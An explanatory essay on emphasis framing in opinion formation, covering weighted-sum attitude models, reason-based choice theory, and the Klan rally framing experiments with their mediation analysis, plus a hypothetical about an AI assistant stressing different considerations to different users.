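# How emphasis framing changes the weight people give to considerations, and whether an assistant that varies its emphasis changes its conclusion

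## Emphasis frames, considerations and weights

Emphasis framing means presenting an issue by stressing some relevant considerations over others. Researchers in political science, psychology and communication study it because the choice of what to stress may change the opinion an audience forms, even when every statement is true. In their standard example, a hate group asks a city for permission to hold a rally. One newspaper covers the request as a free speech issue and writes mostly about the right to assemble and the danger of letting officials choose which views the public may hear. Another covers it as a public order issue, focusing on the clashes at earlier rallies and the number of police needed to keep two crowds apart.

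Both reporters can be accurate about the same rally. *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, 1997) reports experiments built around such a pair of stories about the Ku Klux Klan, and later theorists kept using the example. AI assistants raise the same issue, since an assistant can stress one set of considerations to one user and a different set to another.

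### What a reader weighs

A consideration is any reason a person has for favouring or opposing something. Slothuus (2008), in *More Than Weighting Cognitive Importance*, takes this definition from the political scientist John Zaller. It is broad enough to include values as well as facts.

A resident of the city is deciding whether to support the permit. She thinks that the right to speak covers speech she despises, that rallies of this kind sometimes end in fights, and that police overtime comes out of a budget she would rather spend on schools. What she takes to be true about the issue is the content of her beliefs. How much each consideration counts in her opinion is its importance, or weight. People can share the same beliefs and still weigh them differently. Her neighbour may agree with her that the chance of a fight is about one in ten, and agree about everything else that is likely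 to happen on the day, but oppose the permit while she supports it, because he thinks that risk is too high and she does not.

Accessibility is another property, separate from weight. It is how readily a consideration comes to mind. The resident may think of the overtime bill at once because she read about it that morning, yet regard it as far too minor to decide a question about rights. Free speech may matter a great deal to her without crossing her mind while she watches footage of a brawl. Accessibility and weight are easy to confuse because people often think first of what matters most to them.

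Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) concede in *The Psychology of Framing* that "frame" has no single good definition. This is partly because scholars use the word both for something in a text and for something in a person's mind. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, calls the first a frame in communication, meaning the words, images and style a speaker uses, and the second a frame in thought, meaning what an individual sees as relevant to a situation. An emphasis frame, which many political scientists call an issue frame, is a frame in communication that stresses some relevant considerations over others. It counts as one even if it changes nobody's opinion. Slothuus, following the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani, points out that a frame tends to imply what should be done, so a writer can lean towards a position without stating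 it.

One way the public-order story might change the resident's opinion is through accessibility. The story brings fights to mind, and she judges the permit by whatever is in her mind at the time. Druckman stresses how little thought this would take. If people formed opinions automatically from whichever considerations they had met recently or often, they would have few defences against a politician who repeated the right theme.

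A second possibility is importance change, in which a frame alters the weights of considerations a person already holds. The resident already knew about the fights and had them in mind, but after reading the story she thinks they matter more to this decision than she did before. In content change, by contrast, a frame adds a consideration or alters a belief. The story might introduce her to the idea that rallies can be dangerous, or raise her estimate of the chance of violence from one in a hundred to one in ten.

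Slothuus points out that the same news story can both change the weight of existing considerations and add new ones. A reader who already associates Klan rallies with disorder may give that association more weight, while a reader to whom the idea is new gains a reason to oppose the rally. Both processes can also occur in one person. The first, importance change, and the second, content change, are candidate mediators. A mediator is a variable through which a cause has its effect, while a moderator is a variable on which the size or route of an effect depends. Political knowledge is a moderator if, for example, well-informed readers respond mainly by reweighting considerations and others mainly by learning something new.

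The dispute over what to call a "framing effect" is partly substantive. Thomas Nelson and several of his co-authors would keep the term for importance change. They question how a message that alters beliefs by supplying new information differs from ordinary persuasion. Slothuus replies that this confuses the frame, which is a cause, with one of its possible effects. He seems right, because on the narrower usage the same newspaper article would have a framing effect on a reader who knew about the fights and merely persuade a reader who did not. It is better to identify the frame from the text and then test its effects on people by experiment.

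### Equivalency frames and the disease problem

Another line of research on framing studies equivalency frames, which are logically equivalent wordings of the same information, such as 95% employment and 5% unemployment, or a cost of $250 a month and one of $3,000 a year. The best-known example is a disease problem that the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman gave to university students in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981).

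The students were asked to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak that would probably kill 600 people. One group had to choose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one that offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. A separate group read the same story with the outcomes counted in deaths. Under one programme 400 people would die, and under the other there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would.

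With 600 lives at stake, saving 200 is the same outcome as losing 400, and both groups were offered the same gamble. The expected number of survivors is also the same under either programme, since a third of 600 is 200. Even so, 72% of the first group chose the certain option, compared with 22% of the second.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by how people value gains and losses. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, which the wording sets, and each further life makes less difference to them than the one before. When they count lives saved, saving 200 is therefore worth more than a third of what saving 600 is worth, and the certain option looks good. When they count deaths, losing 400 is more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, and the gamble looks better. Tversky and Kahneman compare this to a view of two mountains, in which the observer's position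 should not change which one looks taller.

Preference invariance is the requirement that a person's preferences should not depend on arbitrary features of how the options are described. The students' choices, taken as a group, violated it. Druckman's discussion of unemployment suggests that a change in weights can't justify those choices. He calls it nonsensical to say that people came to think avoiding 5% unemployment more important than securing 95% employment. Those are two descriptions of one consideration, so there is nothing to reweigh.

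Emphasis frames draw attention to different considerations, which people can reweigh. If the resident first supports the permit and then opposes it because she has come to think that public order matters more than free speech in this case, she has not contradicted herself. She can give a reason for putting one above the other. Druckman concludes that emphasis framing effects do not violate preference invariance, but he does not conclude that they are harmless. Whether someone manipulated the resident depends on how she came to change her mind.

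### What logical equivalence cannot settle

The disease problem is persuasive because its two wordings can be tested for logical equivalence. Two wordings are logically equivalent when no possible situation makes one true and the other false. If they are equivalent, a difference in people's choices cannot come from a difference in the facts stated. The test is less clearly suited to emphasis frames, where it would mean that a speaker who changes the emphasis alters the message if and only if the two versions are not equivalent.

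This does not work, most simply because nearly every pair of emphasis frames fails the test. Earlier rallies could have led to fights whether or not a refusal would restrict lawful speech, so frames that stress these two claims are not equivalent. But two otherwise identical reports of the rally would also fail if only one gave the starting time. Failing the test therefore doesn't show whether a difference is trivial or decisive. Political frames usually fail it. Slothuus doubts that rival politicians and reporters would ever confine themselves to exactly the same information in different words, even if they could. Researchers mostly use other kinds of frames too. *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, by Sahn, Stoker and Lerman, cites a count of 372 political framing experiments, of which only about a tenth used equivalency frames.

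Some pairs of statements look equivalent but make different claims. An example is "keeping this pollution rule will create jobs" and "scrapping this pollution rule will destroy jobs." Keeping the rule could create jobs even if repealing it would destroy none, and Sahn and colleagues class a very similar pair as two distinct ideas. Druckman similarly doubts that asking survey respondents about aid to "poor people" is equivalent to asking about aid to "people on welfare," since many poor people are not on welfare.

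Passing the test does not settle the matter either. Suppose one official says "The march is lawful, but the police expect violence," and a colleague says "The police expect violence, but the march is lawful." Both assert the same two facts, and the order makes no logical difference. But most listeners would think the first official was preparing to refuse a permit and the second to grant one. Survey researchers face the same difficulty when they change the order of two questions. In Druckman's example, pollsters asked about admitting Communist reporters to the United States either before or after asking about admitting American reporters to Communist countries. The wording of each question was the same either way. Druckman still places the case nearer to emphasis framing, because the question about American reporters introduces a norm of even-handedness that a respondent might not otherwise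 have applied.

Even textbook equivalency frames may convey more than their literal meaning. Sahn and colleagues set out this "information leakage" argument. Sports commentators, for example, tend to talk about a team's wins when it is doing well and its losses when it is doing badly. The percentage of wins fixes the percentage of losses exactly, but an audience that has noticed the habit can infer from the wording how the team compares with some ordinary standard. The inference may be mistaken, but it is reasonable, so two statements with the same literal content can leave a sensible listener with different beliefs.

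The test compares texts, so emphasis frames that fail it may differ in ways that matter to nobody, and wordings that pass it may still leave people with different opinions. Whether a change of emphasis alters the message depends partly on what "the message" means. It could mean at least three things: what the text says, what it stresses, or what a reader concludes from it. There is also no neutral version to use as a baseline. As Flusberg and colleagues observe, every message has to take one particular form, and even an even-handed list of considerations has to put one of them first.

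### Two answers to one question

Suppose two people ask an AI assistant whether their city should charge drivers to enter the centre at peak hours. One has already told it that she delivers parcels by van, and the other that his daughter has asthma. The assistant's answer to the van driver starts with the daily cost to people who have to drive, then covers the time they might save on emptier roads, and ends with air quality. Its answer to the father starts with exhaust fumes and children's lungs and ends with the cost to drivers. Both answers contain the same facts, and every sentence in them is accurate.

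An answer's stated conclusion is the position it explicitly endorses, if any. As described, neither answer endorses a position, so neither has a stated conclusion. If both had ended by recommending a one-year trial of the charge, they would have had the same stated conclusion despite their difference in emphasis. If one had recommended the charge and the other had advised against it, their stated conclusions would have differed, and anyone could have confirmed this by comparing the two texts.

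The supported conclusion is the position that a particular reader would reach from an answer, given her beliefs and weights after reading it, so it cannot be identified from the text alone. The van driver may finish reading with the same beliefs as before but give more weight to the cost to drivers, in which case any change is an importance change. If she also learned something new about journey times from the answer, there is a content change as well. In either case, her supported conclusion follows from her resulting beliefs and weights, and it can be opposition to the charge even if the answer doesn't express any.

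The conclusion an answer supports therefore depends on the weights its reader starts with. Two readers with different weights can reach opposite positions from the same text, and a third who cares only about the city's finances might reach the same position from either answer. So if the van driver ends up against the charge and the father ends up for it, that alone does not show that the emphasis caused the difference, because they may have disagreed before they asked. To find out, one would have to know what each would have concluded from the other's answer.

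## How an opinion can change while beliefs stay the same

To work out how an answer affected a reader's conclusion, one has to separate what it did to her weights from what it did to her beliefs. Psychologists have a simple formula that gives each its own place:

A = Σ wᵢvᵢ

A person's attitude to a proposal, A, is positive if she favours it and negative if she opposes it. Each consideration i has a value vᵢ, which is how strong a reason it is for (+) or against (−) the proposal, and a weight wᵢ, which is how much it counts in her opinion. A is the weighted average of the values, with weights that are non-negative and add up to 1.

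### Where the formula comes from

The formula comes partly from expectancy-value theory, which the psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen applied to attitudes. In this theory, a person's attitude toward a thing is a sum over the features it might have. Each feature contributes her estimate of how likely the thing is to have it, multiplied by how good or bad she would find it. Suppose the resident who is deciding about the rally permit puts the chance of a fight at one in ten and would score a fight that was sure to happen at −20. Public order then has a value of −2. If she came to think the chance was one in five, the value would be −4, even though she minded fights no more than before.

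The theory in this basic form has no separate term for importance, but Norman Anderson's information integration theory does. It holds that people give each piece of information a value and a weight, and then combine them. Birnbaum, Wong and Wong (1976) illustrate this with conflicting Egyptian and Israeli reports of aircraft losses. A reader might average the two figures, with her estimate falling closer to the one from the source she finds more credible. If she came to trust the other source more, her estimate would move towards its figure, even though neither report had changed.

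Whether people add or average considerations matters when they learn something new. Suppose the resident had only thought about free speech, worth +3, and then heard that the rally would bring the cafés some trade, which she considers a mild point in favour, worth +1. Her support rises to 4 if she adds the two values, but falls to 2 if she averages them with equal weights, because the weak argument dilutes the strong one. Anderson and his colleagues found averaging far more often than adding, which is a good reason to make the weights sum to 1.

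The formula is an approximation. In *Morality Judgments* (1972), Birnbaum asked people to rate pairs of bad acts, such as taking a tip meant for a waitress and poisoning a neighbour's noisy dog. The ratings depended on how far apart the two acts' values were, as well as on their average. If each act had a constant weight, only the average would matter. A model that allowed for this difference accounted for more than half of the variance that the additive models had left unexplained. So the weight of a consideration may depend on what appears beside it.

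### Two routes to the same opinion

The resident gives free speech a value of +3 and public order a value of −2. Before she reads anything, her weights are 0.35 and 0.65:

A = (0.35 × 3) + (0.65 × −2) = 1.05 − 1.30 = −0.25

She is slightly against the permit. She then reads the newspaper story about free speech and learns nothing new, but afterwards she gives the two considerations equal weight. Her attitude is now 1.5 − 1.0 = +0.5, so she supports the permit. She hasn't changed her mind about how likely a fight is or how bad it would be.

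If w is the weight she gives to free speech, her attitude is 3w − 2(1 − w), or 5w − 2, which is zero when w is 0.4. A shift in w from 0.39 to 0.41 therefore moves her from opposing to supporting. A shift from 0.5 to 0.9 changes her attitude twenty times as much, but she remains a supporter. A poll that counted only supporters and opponents would detect only the smaller shift.

Now suppose her weights stay at 0.35 and 0.65, but she learns from the story that officials once used the same rule to refuse a march she would have joined. Free speech now seems to her a stronger reason to grant the permit. She supports the permit once the value of free speech rises above about 3.71 (1.30 divided by 0.35), and her attitude reaches +0.5 when that value is about 5.14. Her attitude would also reach +0.5 if she learned instead that the chance of a fight was a little over 4%, not 10%. In all these cases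 she starts at −0.25 and ends at +0.5, so her opinion alone does not show whether her weights or her beliefs changed.

In a purely additive model, examining an opinion more closely does not show whether a consideration's value or its weight changed, because doubling the value and halving the weight leaves every prediction the same. An averaging model helps somewhat, because giving one consideration more weight reduces the influence of the others, which experimenters can detect by presenting considerations in different combinations. Even so, researchers can attribute an effect to weights too quickly. Huang (2020) points out that work on persuasion had assumed that people give less weight to a message when it seems far from what they already believe. The distance could instead affect the value they assign to the message, both value and weight, or neither.

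### What each process predicts

Researchers can't tell from the opinion alone whether it changed through accessibility, importance change or content change, so they have to measure something else. Each process should have different measurable effects.

We can express accessibility in the formula by giving a consideration no weight whenever a person doesn't think of it. Suppose the resident thinks only of public order 65% of the time and only of free speech the other 35%. Over many occasions her attitude averages −0.25, the same as if she weighed both every time. But on any one occasion it is either −2 or +3, so asking her repeatedly would distinguish the two cases. Response times would test accessibility more directly, since she should respond faster to words or questions about public order after reading a story that stresses it.

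If the story works through importance change, she should rate the considerations it stresses as more important. She need not respond to them any faster, because she already had them in mind. Her beliefs about the rally should match those of someone who read a different story.

A change in what she believes should appear in measures of belief, such as her estimate of the chance of violence, or as a new reason for or against the permit.

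| Process | Response times | Importance ratings | Belief measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Faster for the stressed considerations | No change required | No change |
| Importance change | No change required | Higher for the stressed considerations | No change |
| Content change | No change required | May change as a result of new beliefs | Beliefs change or new considerations appear |

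Slothuus measured both importance and content in an experiment on Danish welfare policy. To measure importance, he asked participants to rate five considerations, including the incentive to work and the idea that nobody should be poor. To measure content, he asked why people receive welfare, using four items that blamed the recipients, for instance for lacking moral standards, and five that blamed outside causes, such as firms that hire only highly efficient workers. He asked these questions after participants had read an article, because asking earlier might have revealed the purpose of the study. He could therefore compare groups who had read different articles, but not observe changes in any one person's ratings.

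A person may rate a consideration as more important because her beliefs have changed, even if its weight has not. Suppose a story raises the resident's estimate of the chance of a fight from one in a hundred to one in ten, so the value of public order goes from −0.2 to −2. With her weights still at 0.35 and 0.65, her attitude falls from +0.92 to −0.25. If a researcher asked how important public order was to her opinion, she could truthfully give a higher rating than before, because its contribution to the sum is ten times as large. A higher rating is therefore good evidence of importance change only if her relevant beliefs are unchanged. A belief measure can rule out changes only in the beliefs it covers. Slothuus's items about why people are on welfare, for example, would not detect a new belief about whether lower benefits get people into work.

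A new consideration can also be mistaken for importance change. Suppose the resident learns that the group would probably sue if the city refused, which she counts as a reason worth +2 in favour of the permit. She gives it a weight of 0.2 and shrinks the other weights in proportion, to 0.28 for free speech and 0.52 for public order. Her attitude is now +0.2. If a researcher had asked her to divide 100 points among her considerations, public order would have dropped from 65 to 52, as if it had become less important to her. But she still gives public order nearly twice the weight of free speech, and the prospect of a lawsuit changed her mind. Rating each consideration on its own scale makes this mistake less likely.

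The processes also differ in whom they should affect. Nelson, Oxley and Clawson, in *Toward a Psychology of Framing Effects* (1997), argue that a frame affects only people who already have relevant beliefs in memory, so well-informed people should be at least as susceptible as others. Slothuus agrees about importance change but expects content change to be strongest among moderately informed people, because the least informed often fail to take in a political message and the best informed are more likely to take it in and reject it. So far, tests of the processes have supported importance change and content change more than accessibility.

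### When new weights cannot reverse an opinion

A weighted average can't fall outside the range of the values being averaged. If the resident's only considerations are free speech at +3 and the cafés' trade at +1, her attitude must lie between +1 and +3 however she weighs them. A story that stresses the trade can weaken her support for the permit, but it can't turn her against the permit unless she also has a reason to oppose it.

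This gives researchers a possible test. If someone's considerations all point one way and a story reverses her opinion, the story must have done something other than change how important those considerations are to her. The test is reliable only if the list of her considerations is complete. She may have left out a worry about fights because it hadn't occurred to her that day, and the story might then have reminded her of it without teaching her anything.

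A reversal is possible when there are considerations on both sides, but it is not always likely. With free speech at +3 and public order at only −0.2, the resident would oppose the permit only if she gave free speech a weight below about 0.06. An existing opinion can also prevent a reversal. Anderson's averaging model includes an initial impression with its own weight. Suppose the resident has long been mildly in favour of such permits, at +1, and gives that prior view as much weight as all her current considerations combined. A change in weights that would reverse the opinion of someone with no prior view, from −0.25 to +0.5, then strengthens the resident's existing support from +0.375 to +0.75.

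### Reasons that motivate and reasons that do not

In the weighted-sum model, a consideration can count a little more or a little less. *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013) presents a formal theory in which a consideration either motivates a person or does not. The theory is a response to standard rational choice theory, which treats a person's preferences over fully described outcomes as fixed. On the standard theory, new information can change which action she thinks will bring about the outcome she wants, but deliberation cannot change which outcome she wants.

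Dietrich and List treat a reason as a proposition that is true of some alternatives and false of others. In a given state of mind, a person has a set of motivating reasons, and her preferences may change when that set changes. Dietrich and List impose two conditions. If exactly the same motivating reasons are true of two alternatives, she is indifferent between them. If further reasons start to motivate her but none of them is true of either alternative, her preference between the two stays the same.

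Given a mild assumption about which sets of reasons can motivate her, they prove that her preferences meet both conditions if and only if a single "weighing relation" can represent those preferences. This relation ranks combinations of reasons and stays fixed while M varies. She weakly prefers alternative x to y exactly when the relation ranks the motivating reasons true of x at least as high as those true of y.

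Their health care example shows how a preference can reverse without new information. One policy covers everyone but is expensive for the person choosing, and another is cheap for her but doesn't cover everyone. Her weighing relation ranks universal coverage above cheapness, so she prefers the universal policy whenever coverage motivates her. If only cheapness motivates her, she prefers the cheap one. In both cases she knows what each policy offers and ranks the reasons the same way.

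In a special case of the theory, each reason has a number, and the person adds up the numbers of the motivating reasons that are true of each alternative. Dietrich and List call these numbers weights, but they can be negative, so each corresponds to the whole product wᵢvᵢ in the weighted-sum model. For the resident, free speech adds 1.05 to the total for granting the permit and public order subtracts 1.30, while the total for refusing can be set at zero. She refuses if both reasons motivate her and grants the permit if only free speech does. But if both motivate her before and after she reads the story, her preference must stay the same. In this theory, the weight of free speech cannot rise from 0.35 to 0.5 unless the weighing relation itself changes.

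Dietrich and List's defence of their second condition suggests a way round this. They imagine a diner who prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant, then reverses his preference when the serving of Bordeaux starts to matter to him, although neither place serves wine. They argue that a second reason, the sophistication of the food, must also have begun to motivate him. Similarly, the resident may always have known that a refusal would let officials choose between viewpoints, but this may have begun to motivate the resident only after the story. The explanation is plausible in a particular case, but if researchers could use it whenever a weight seemed to shift, no result could count against the theory. They would therefore need separate evidence that the extra reason had started to matter.

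In other ways the theory is more permissive than the weighted-sum model. Dietrich and List describe a buyer choosing between a Hummer that is fast and big, a Beetle that is fast and environmentally friendly, and a hybrid that is big and environmentally friendly. The buyer's weighing relation ranks speed above size, size above environmental friendliness, and environmental friendliness above speed. No set of numerical weights could produce that circular ranking, yet his preferences among the cars are consistent as long as the same reasons motivate him throughout. They can become circular if his motivating reasons vary from one comparison to the next. A salesman who made only true statements about the cars could get him to prefer the Beetle to the hybrid by stressing speed and size, the hybrid to the Hummer by stressing speed and the environment, and the Hummer to the Beetle by stressing size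 and the environment.

The theory also leaves open how a reason becomes motivating, and not all the possible answers match importance change. A person may start to draw a new distinction, which is closer to content change. She may begin to attend to something she already knew. Or she may come to understand it more vividly, as when a policy maker who knew that an invasion meant war hears someone describe living through a war. Her estimate of the chance of war could stay the same, so a questionnaire about likelihoods would show no change in her beliefs, though it seems odd to say she has learned nothing.

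*A model of non-informational preference change* (Dietrich and List, 2011) had already argued that experience can change preferences in ways that learning new facts does not explain. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) extends the approach to cases where the properties that motivate someone vary with the context of choice. A newspaper's emphasis could be part of such a context. The 2013 paper leaves open whether deliberation can also change the weighing relation. If the resident and her neighbour agree about everything likely to happen at the rally and are motivated by the same reasons, they can disagree only about the weighing relation.

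## The experiments that found a change in importance

The Klan experiments tested two of the three processes. After participants had seen a news story about the rally, Nelson and colleagues measured how important free speech and public order were to them and how accessible each idea was. The story they saw affected how important public order was to them but had no detectable effect on accessibility. Nelson and colleagues concluded that frames change tolerance by changing the importance of values people already hold.

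### Two newscasts about one rally

In the first experiment, Nelson and colleagues randomly assigned students to watch one of two local newscasts, which were identical until the last story, about a Klan rally in central Ohio. One newscast presented the rally as a free speech issue, and the other as a disruption of public order that threatened to turn violent. Because assignment was random, the two groups on average held the same prior views of the Klan and differed only in which story they saw.

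Immediately afterwards, the students answered two questions about their tolerance for the Klan's speeches and rallies, each on a seven-point scale. The researchers then used further questions to measure how important the students thought free speech and public order were.

The figures below come from *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010), which reanalyzes the experiment to demonstrate a statistical method. The data cover 136 students, of whom 69 saw the public order story and 67 saw the free speech story.

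| Average rating | Public order story | Free speech story | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of free speech | 5.25 | 5.49 | −0.23 (0.24) |
| Importance of public order | 5.43 | 4.75 | +0.67 (0.30) |
| Tolerance for the Klan | 2.59 | 3.13 | −0.54 (0.34) |

The standard error is how much an estimate typically varies by chance from one sample to another. By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error. Here, only the difference in the importance of public order is that large.

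Students who saw the public order story were less tolerant by about half a point, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Imai and colleagues report that the original analysis found a significant difference in tolerance, but the 95% confidence interval in their own analysis, −1.21 to +0.13, includes zero. The two analyses may have scored tolerance differently, since the original used two scales and the reanalysis reports one measure.

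In a second experiment, Nelson and colleagues presented the frames through a simulated electronic news service and replicated their findings, including the effect on tolerance. Because the medium changed, the first result is less likely to have come from something peculiar to the two broadcasts, such as the footage or the reporter's manner.

If 4 was the neutral point on the scale, the average student opposed the Klan's activities after either story, but less strongly after the free speech story. The averages don't show how many students would have changed sides. Some may have been close to neutral, like the resident whose attitude was −0.25, while others may have been so firmly opposed that no news story would have persuaded them.

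### What happened to importance

Students who saw the free speech story rated free speech as more important than public order, by 5.49 to 4.75. Students who saw the other story rated public order slightly higher, by 5.43 to 5.25. About three-quarters of this reversal came from the ratings of public order. The stories may have made little difference to the ratings of free speech because students already valued it highly, but the averages alone are not enough to confirm that.

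They also can't show which story was responsible, only that the choice between the two mattered. The public order story may have made public order seem more important, the free speech story may have made it seem less important, or both. Finding out would require a third group that saw a neutral report or no report.

It is also unclear exactly what the students were rating. Scheufele (2000) quotes Nelson and colleagues' definition, in which a frame gives some considerations "greater apparent relevance to the issue" than another frame would. This relevance is close to weight in the weighted-sum model, which concerns an opinion on one issue. Imai and colleagues, however, describe the mediator as a general attitude about public order. The resident could watch the news and decide that public order should count for more in the decision about this rally, without caring more about public order in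 general.

The students probably had the rally in mind when they answered, because a difference of two-thirds of a point after one news item would be surprisingly large if the ratings measured only a general value. If so, the ratings are a better measure of weight, but they are also more likely to be affected by the students' beliefs about the rally. For example, a student who had just learned that the rally might turn violent had a new reason to call public order important.

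### How much of the effect went through public order

To show that the stories affected tolerance through importance, researchers need evidence that the stories changed how much importance people gave to public order, and that this importance in turn affected tolerance. A mediation analysis estimates each effect and multiplies the two estimates.

The first step is the difference of 0.674 in the table. For the second, the analysis compares students who saw the same story but rated public order differently. Each extra point of importance went with about 0.76 points less tolerance, which gives:

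0.674 × −0.76 ≈ −0.51

The total difference in tolerance was −0.54. The indirect effect through public order values accounts for nearly all of it, leaving only −0.03 for everything else. The exact share is uncertain, because the confidence interval for the indirect effect runs from −0.97 to −0.05.

That interval excludes zero, but the interval for the total effect includes it. This can happen because the total effect comes from comparing tolerance scores directly, and those scores varied a great deal within each group. The indirect effect combines the change in importance with the relationship between importance and tolerance, which was strong (the correlation was about −0.68 among students who had seen the same story).

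What the analysis is trying to estimate is easier to see for a single student:

δ(t) = Y(t, M(1)) − Y(t, M(0))

Here Y is her tolerance and t is the story she watches. M(1) is the importance she would give public order after the public order story, and M(0) is the importance she would give it after the free speech story. The indirect effect, δ(t), is how much her tolerance would change if the story stayed the same but her importance rating changed from M(0) to M(1). If she watches the free speech story, researchers can observe her tolerance when her rating is M(0), but not what it would have been if she had watched the same story and her rating had been M(1).

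The analysis must therefore use other students to fill in the missing case. This works only if, among students who saw the same story, nothing else affected both how important they thought public order was and how tolerant they were. Nelson and colleagues randomised the stories but could not randomise importance, so this assumption may well be false. For example, a student who detests the Klan might be unwilling to let it march and also quick to say that public order matters.

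Imai and colleagues tested how strong such a hidden influence would have to be, measuring its strength as the correlation it would create between the parts of importance and tolerance that their model left unexplained. The estimated indirect effect would stay negative unless that correlation was below −0.68, although the confidence interval would start to include zero at about −0.49. They were particularly concerned about political ideology, since conservatives tend to care more about public order and are in some cases more sympathetic to groups like the Klan. But an influence that raises both importance and tolerance would hide part of the indirect effect, so allowing for it would make the estimate more negative. Detesting the Klan is more of a problem because it would push importance and tolerance in opposite directions.

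Their test covers only influences present before the broadcast. If the public order story made a student think violence was more likely, that belief could have made her less tolerant and also led her to rate public order as more important. Her opinion would then seem to have changed because public order mattered more to her, when the new belief had changed it.

The students said how tolerant they were before they rated the two values, so some may have chosen ratings to justify the answer they had already given. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that another psychologist might expect opinions about the rally to change more general attitudes, rather than the reverse. A strong correlation between importance and tolerance would fit either explanation.

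The result is still evidence that framing can change people's opinions by changing how important they think a consideration is. The students' importance ratings changed along with their opinions, and by enough to explain the change in opinion if the assumptions hold. This doesn't rule out a change in their beliefs as well, because a rating of how important public order is doesn't measure how likely someone thinks a fight is.

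### The test of accessibility

Nelson and colleagues measured accessibility by response latency, the time a person takes to respond. If the public order story worked by making disorder more accessible, people who saw it should have responded faster to ideas about disorder, relative to ideas about free speech, than people who saw the other story.

The comparison has to be relative because some people respond faster than others to everything. Suppose one student takes 600 milliseconds to respond to an idea about free speech and 580 to one about public order, while another takes 900 and 880. Both respond to the public order idea 20 milliseconds faster. An accessibility effect would appear as a change in that difference.

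Framing did not change the relative accessibility of the two concepts. If the stories left accessibility unchanged, it cannot explain their effect on tolerance, however strongly it might affect opinions in other circumstances, because the first number in the multiplication above would be zero. Scheufele likewise attributes most of the framing effect in this line of research to importance and only a minor part to accessibility.

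The null result is weaker evidence than this suggests, because the difference in accessibility may have been too small to detect. Any report about whether the Klan should be allowed to rally might also bring both values to mind, whichever one it stresses. The two groups would then show the same relative accessibility, even if both stories had made both values more accessible. The result therefore counts against accessibility as the reason the two stories had different effects, but it doesn't show that a consideration can affect an opinion without coming to mind.

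Even so, the finding makes it less likely that the stories changed opinions automatically, through whichever idea was foremost in students' minds. Students may have given public order more weight because they judged that it should count for more in this case. The experiment does not show that each student judged this carefully, since people can also change how much weight they give a consideration with little thought.

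### Measuring importance and belief together

In *Issue Framing Effects on Belief Importance and Opinion* (1999), Nelson and Oxley reported two laboratory experiments that measured both the importance and the content of people's beliefs. They argued that issue frames change opinions by changing how much importance people give to their beliefs.

Measuring both makes it possible to compare the two routes in a path analysis, a set of equations that estimates how much of an effect passes through each mediator. In its simplest form, the analysis has three equations:

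I = a₁T + other influences

C = a₂T + other influences

O = b₁I + b₂C + cT + other influences

T is the frame a person saw, I is the importance they give a consideration, C is the relevant belief, and O is their opinion. The frame's effect through importance is a₁b₁, and its effect through belief is a₂b₂. The effect that passes through neither is c.

Suppose researchers ran such a study in the resident's city, with invented numbers. The public order story raises the rated importance of public order by 0.6 points and the rated likelihood of violence by 0.1. Support for the permit falls by 0.5 for each extra point of importance among people with the same belief, and by 0.8 for each extra point of likelihood among people who give public order the same importance. The effects are then:

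Through importance: 0.6 × −0.5 = −0.30

Through belief: 0.1 × −0.8 = −0.08

In this example, a one-point change in belief affects support more than a one-point change in importance. But importance accounts for most of the framing effect, because the story hardly changed what people believed. Beliefs can therefore matter a lot to people's opinions even when importance is clearly the main mediator. A message that changed those beliefs might have a much larger effect.

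Importance ratings can reflect people's beliefs. Including both measures also helps with this problem, because the analysis then estimates the effect of importance among people who expect the same amount of violence.

This still doesn't show which change came first. Suppose a third of the 0.6-point rise in importance happened because the story made people think violence was more likely. The three equations would include the resulting −0.10 in the effect through importance, although it began with a change in belief. To show this, researchers would have to add a path from belief to importance and have some reason to think that belief influenced importance rather than the reverse.

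If a study measures belief with one vague question and importance with several good ones, its analysis will also tend to understate the effect through belief.

### Who can give a consideration more weight

Another way to distinguish a change in importance from learning is to compare people who know different amounts about politics. In *Toward a Psychology of Framing Effects*, Nelson, Oxley and Clawson ran an experiment to test hypotheses about how framing interacts with the audience's political sophistication. They reported that the results supported their view that framing does more than persuade people by changing their beliefs.

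Their argument depends on the fact that a consideration can become more important to a person only if she already has it. Suppose a news story stresses the danger of letting officials choose between viewpoints, but assumes the audience already knows why this is dangerous. The resident, who has thought about this danger before, can decide that it should count for more. Someone who has never considered it may not see why it is a reason to grant the permit.

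This is why Nelson, Oxley and Clawson expected well-informed people to be at least as susceptible to framing as others. If frames worked only by supplying facts, well-informed people should often respond less, because they would already know many of them. Researchers can test these predictions by comparing the size of the framing effect in better-informed and less-informed people.

The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because knowledge can also make importance change less effective. Suppose the resident has only her two original considerations, worth +3 and −2, and weighs them equally, so her attitude is +0.5. If a story doubles the weight of the negative one relative to the other, her attitude falls to −0.33 and she opposes the permit. A better-informed resident who equally weighs two considerations worth +3 each and two worth −2 each also starts at +0.5. If the story doubles the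 relative weight of one of her negative considerations, her attitude falls only to zero. The same change affects her less because her other considerations hold more of the total weight.

So a well-informed person may be more able to reweigh the consideration a frame stresses, yet change her opinion less when she does. This could help explain why, as Druckman notes, the findings of Nelson, Oxley and Clawson on political information conflict with those of two other studies. Sophistication is also only a rough guide to whether someone holds a particular consideration. A person who knows little about politics may have lived near an earlier rally and have strong views about public order. A more direct test would be to ask people for their considerations some time before showing them a frame, then check whether the frame's effect depends on already holding the consideration it stresses.

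For the Klan stories, most participants probably met the precondition, since American students would have known something about the Klan and had some idea of both free speech and public order. The rally was therefore a favourable case for finding a change in importance, and the result may not carry over to an unfamiliar policy, where most people have few considerations to reweigh.

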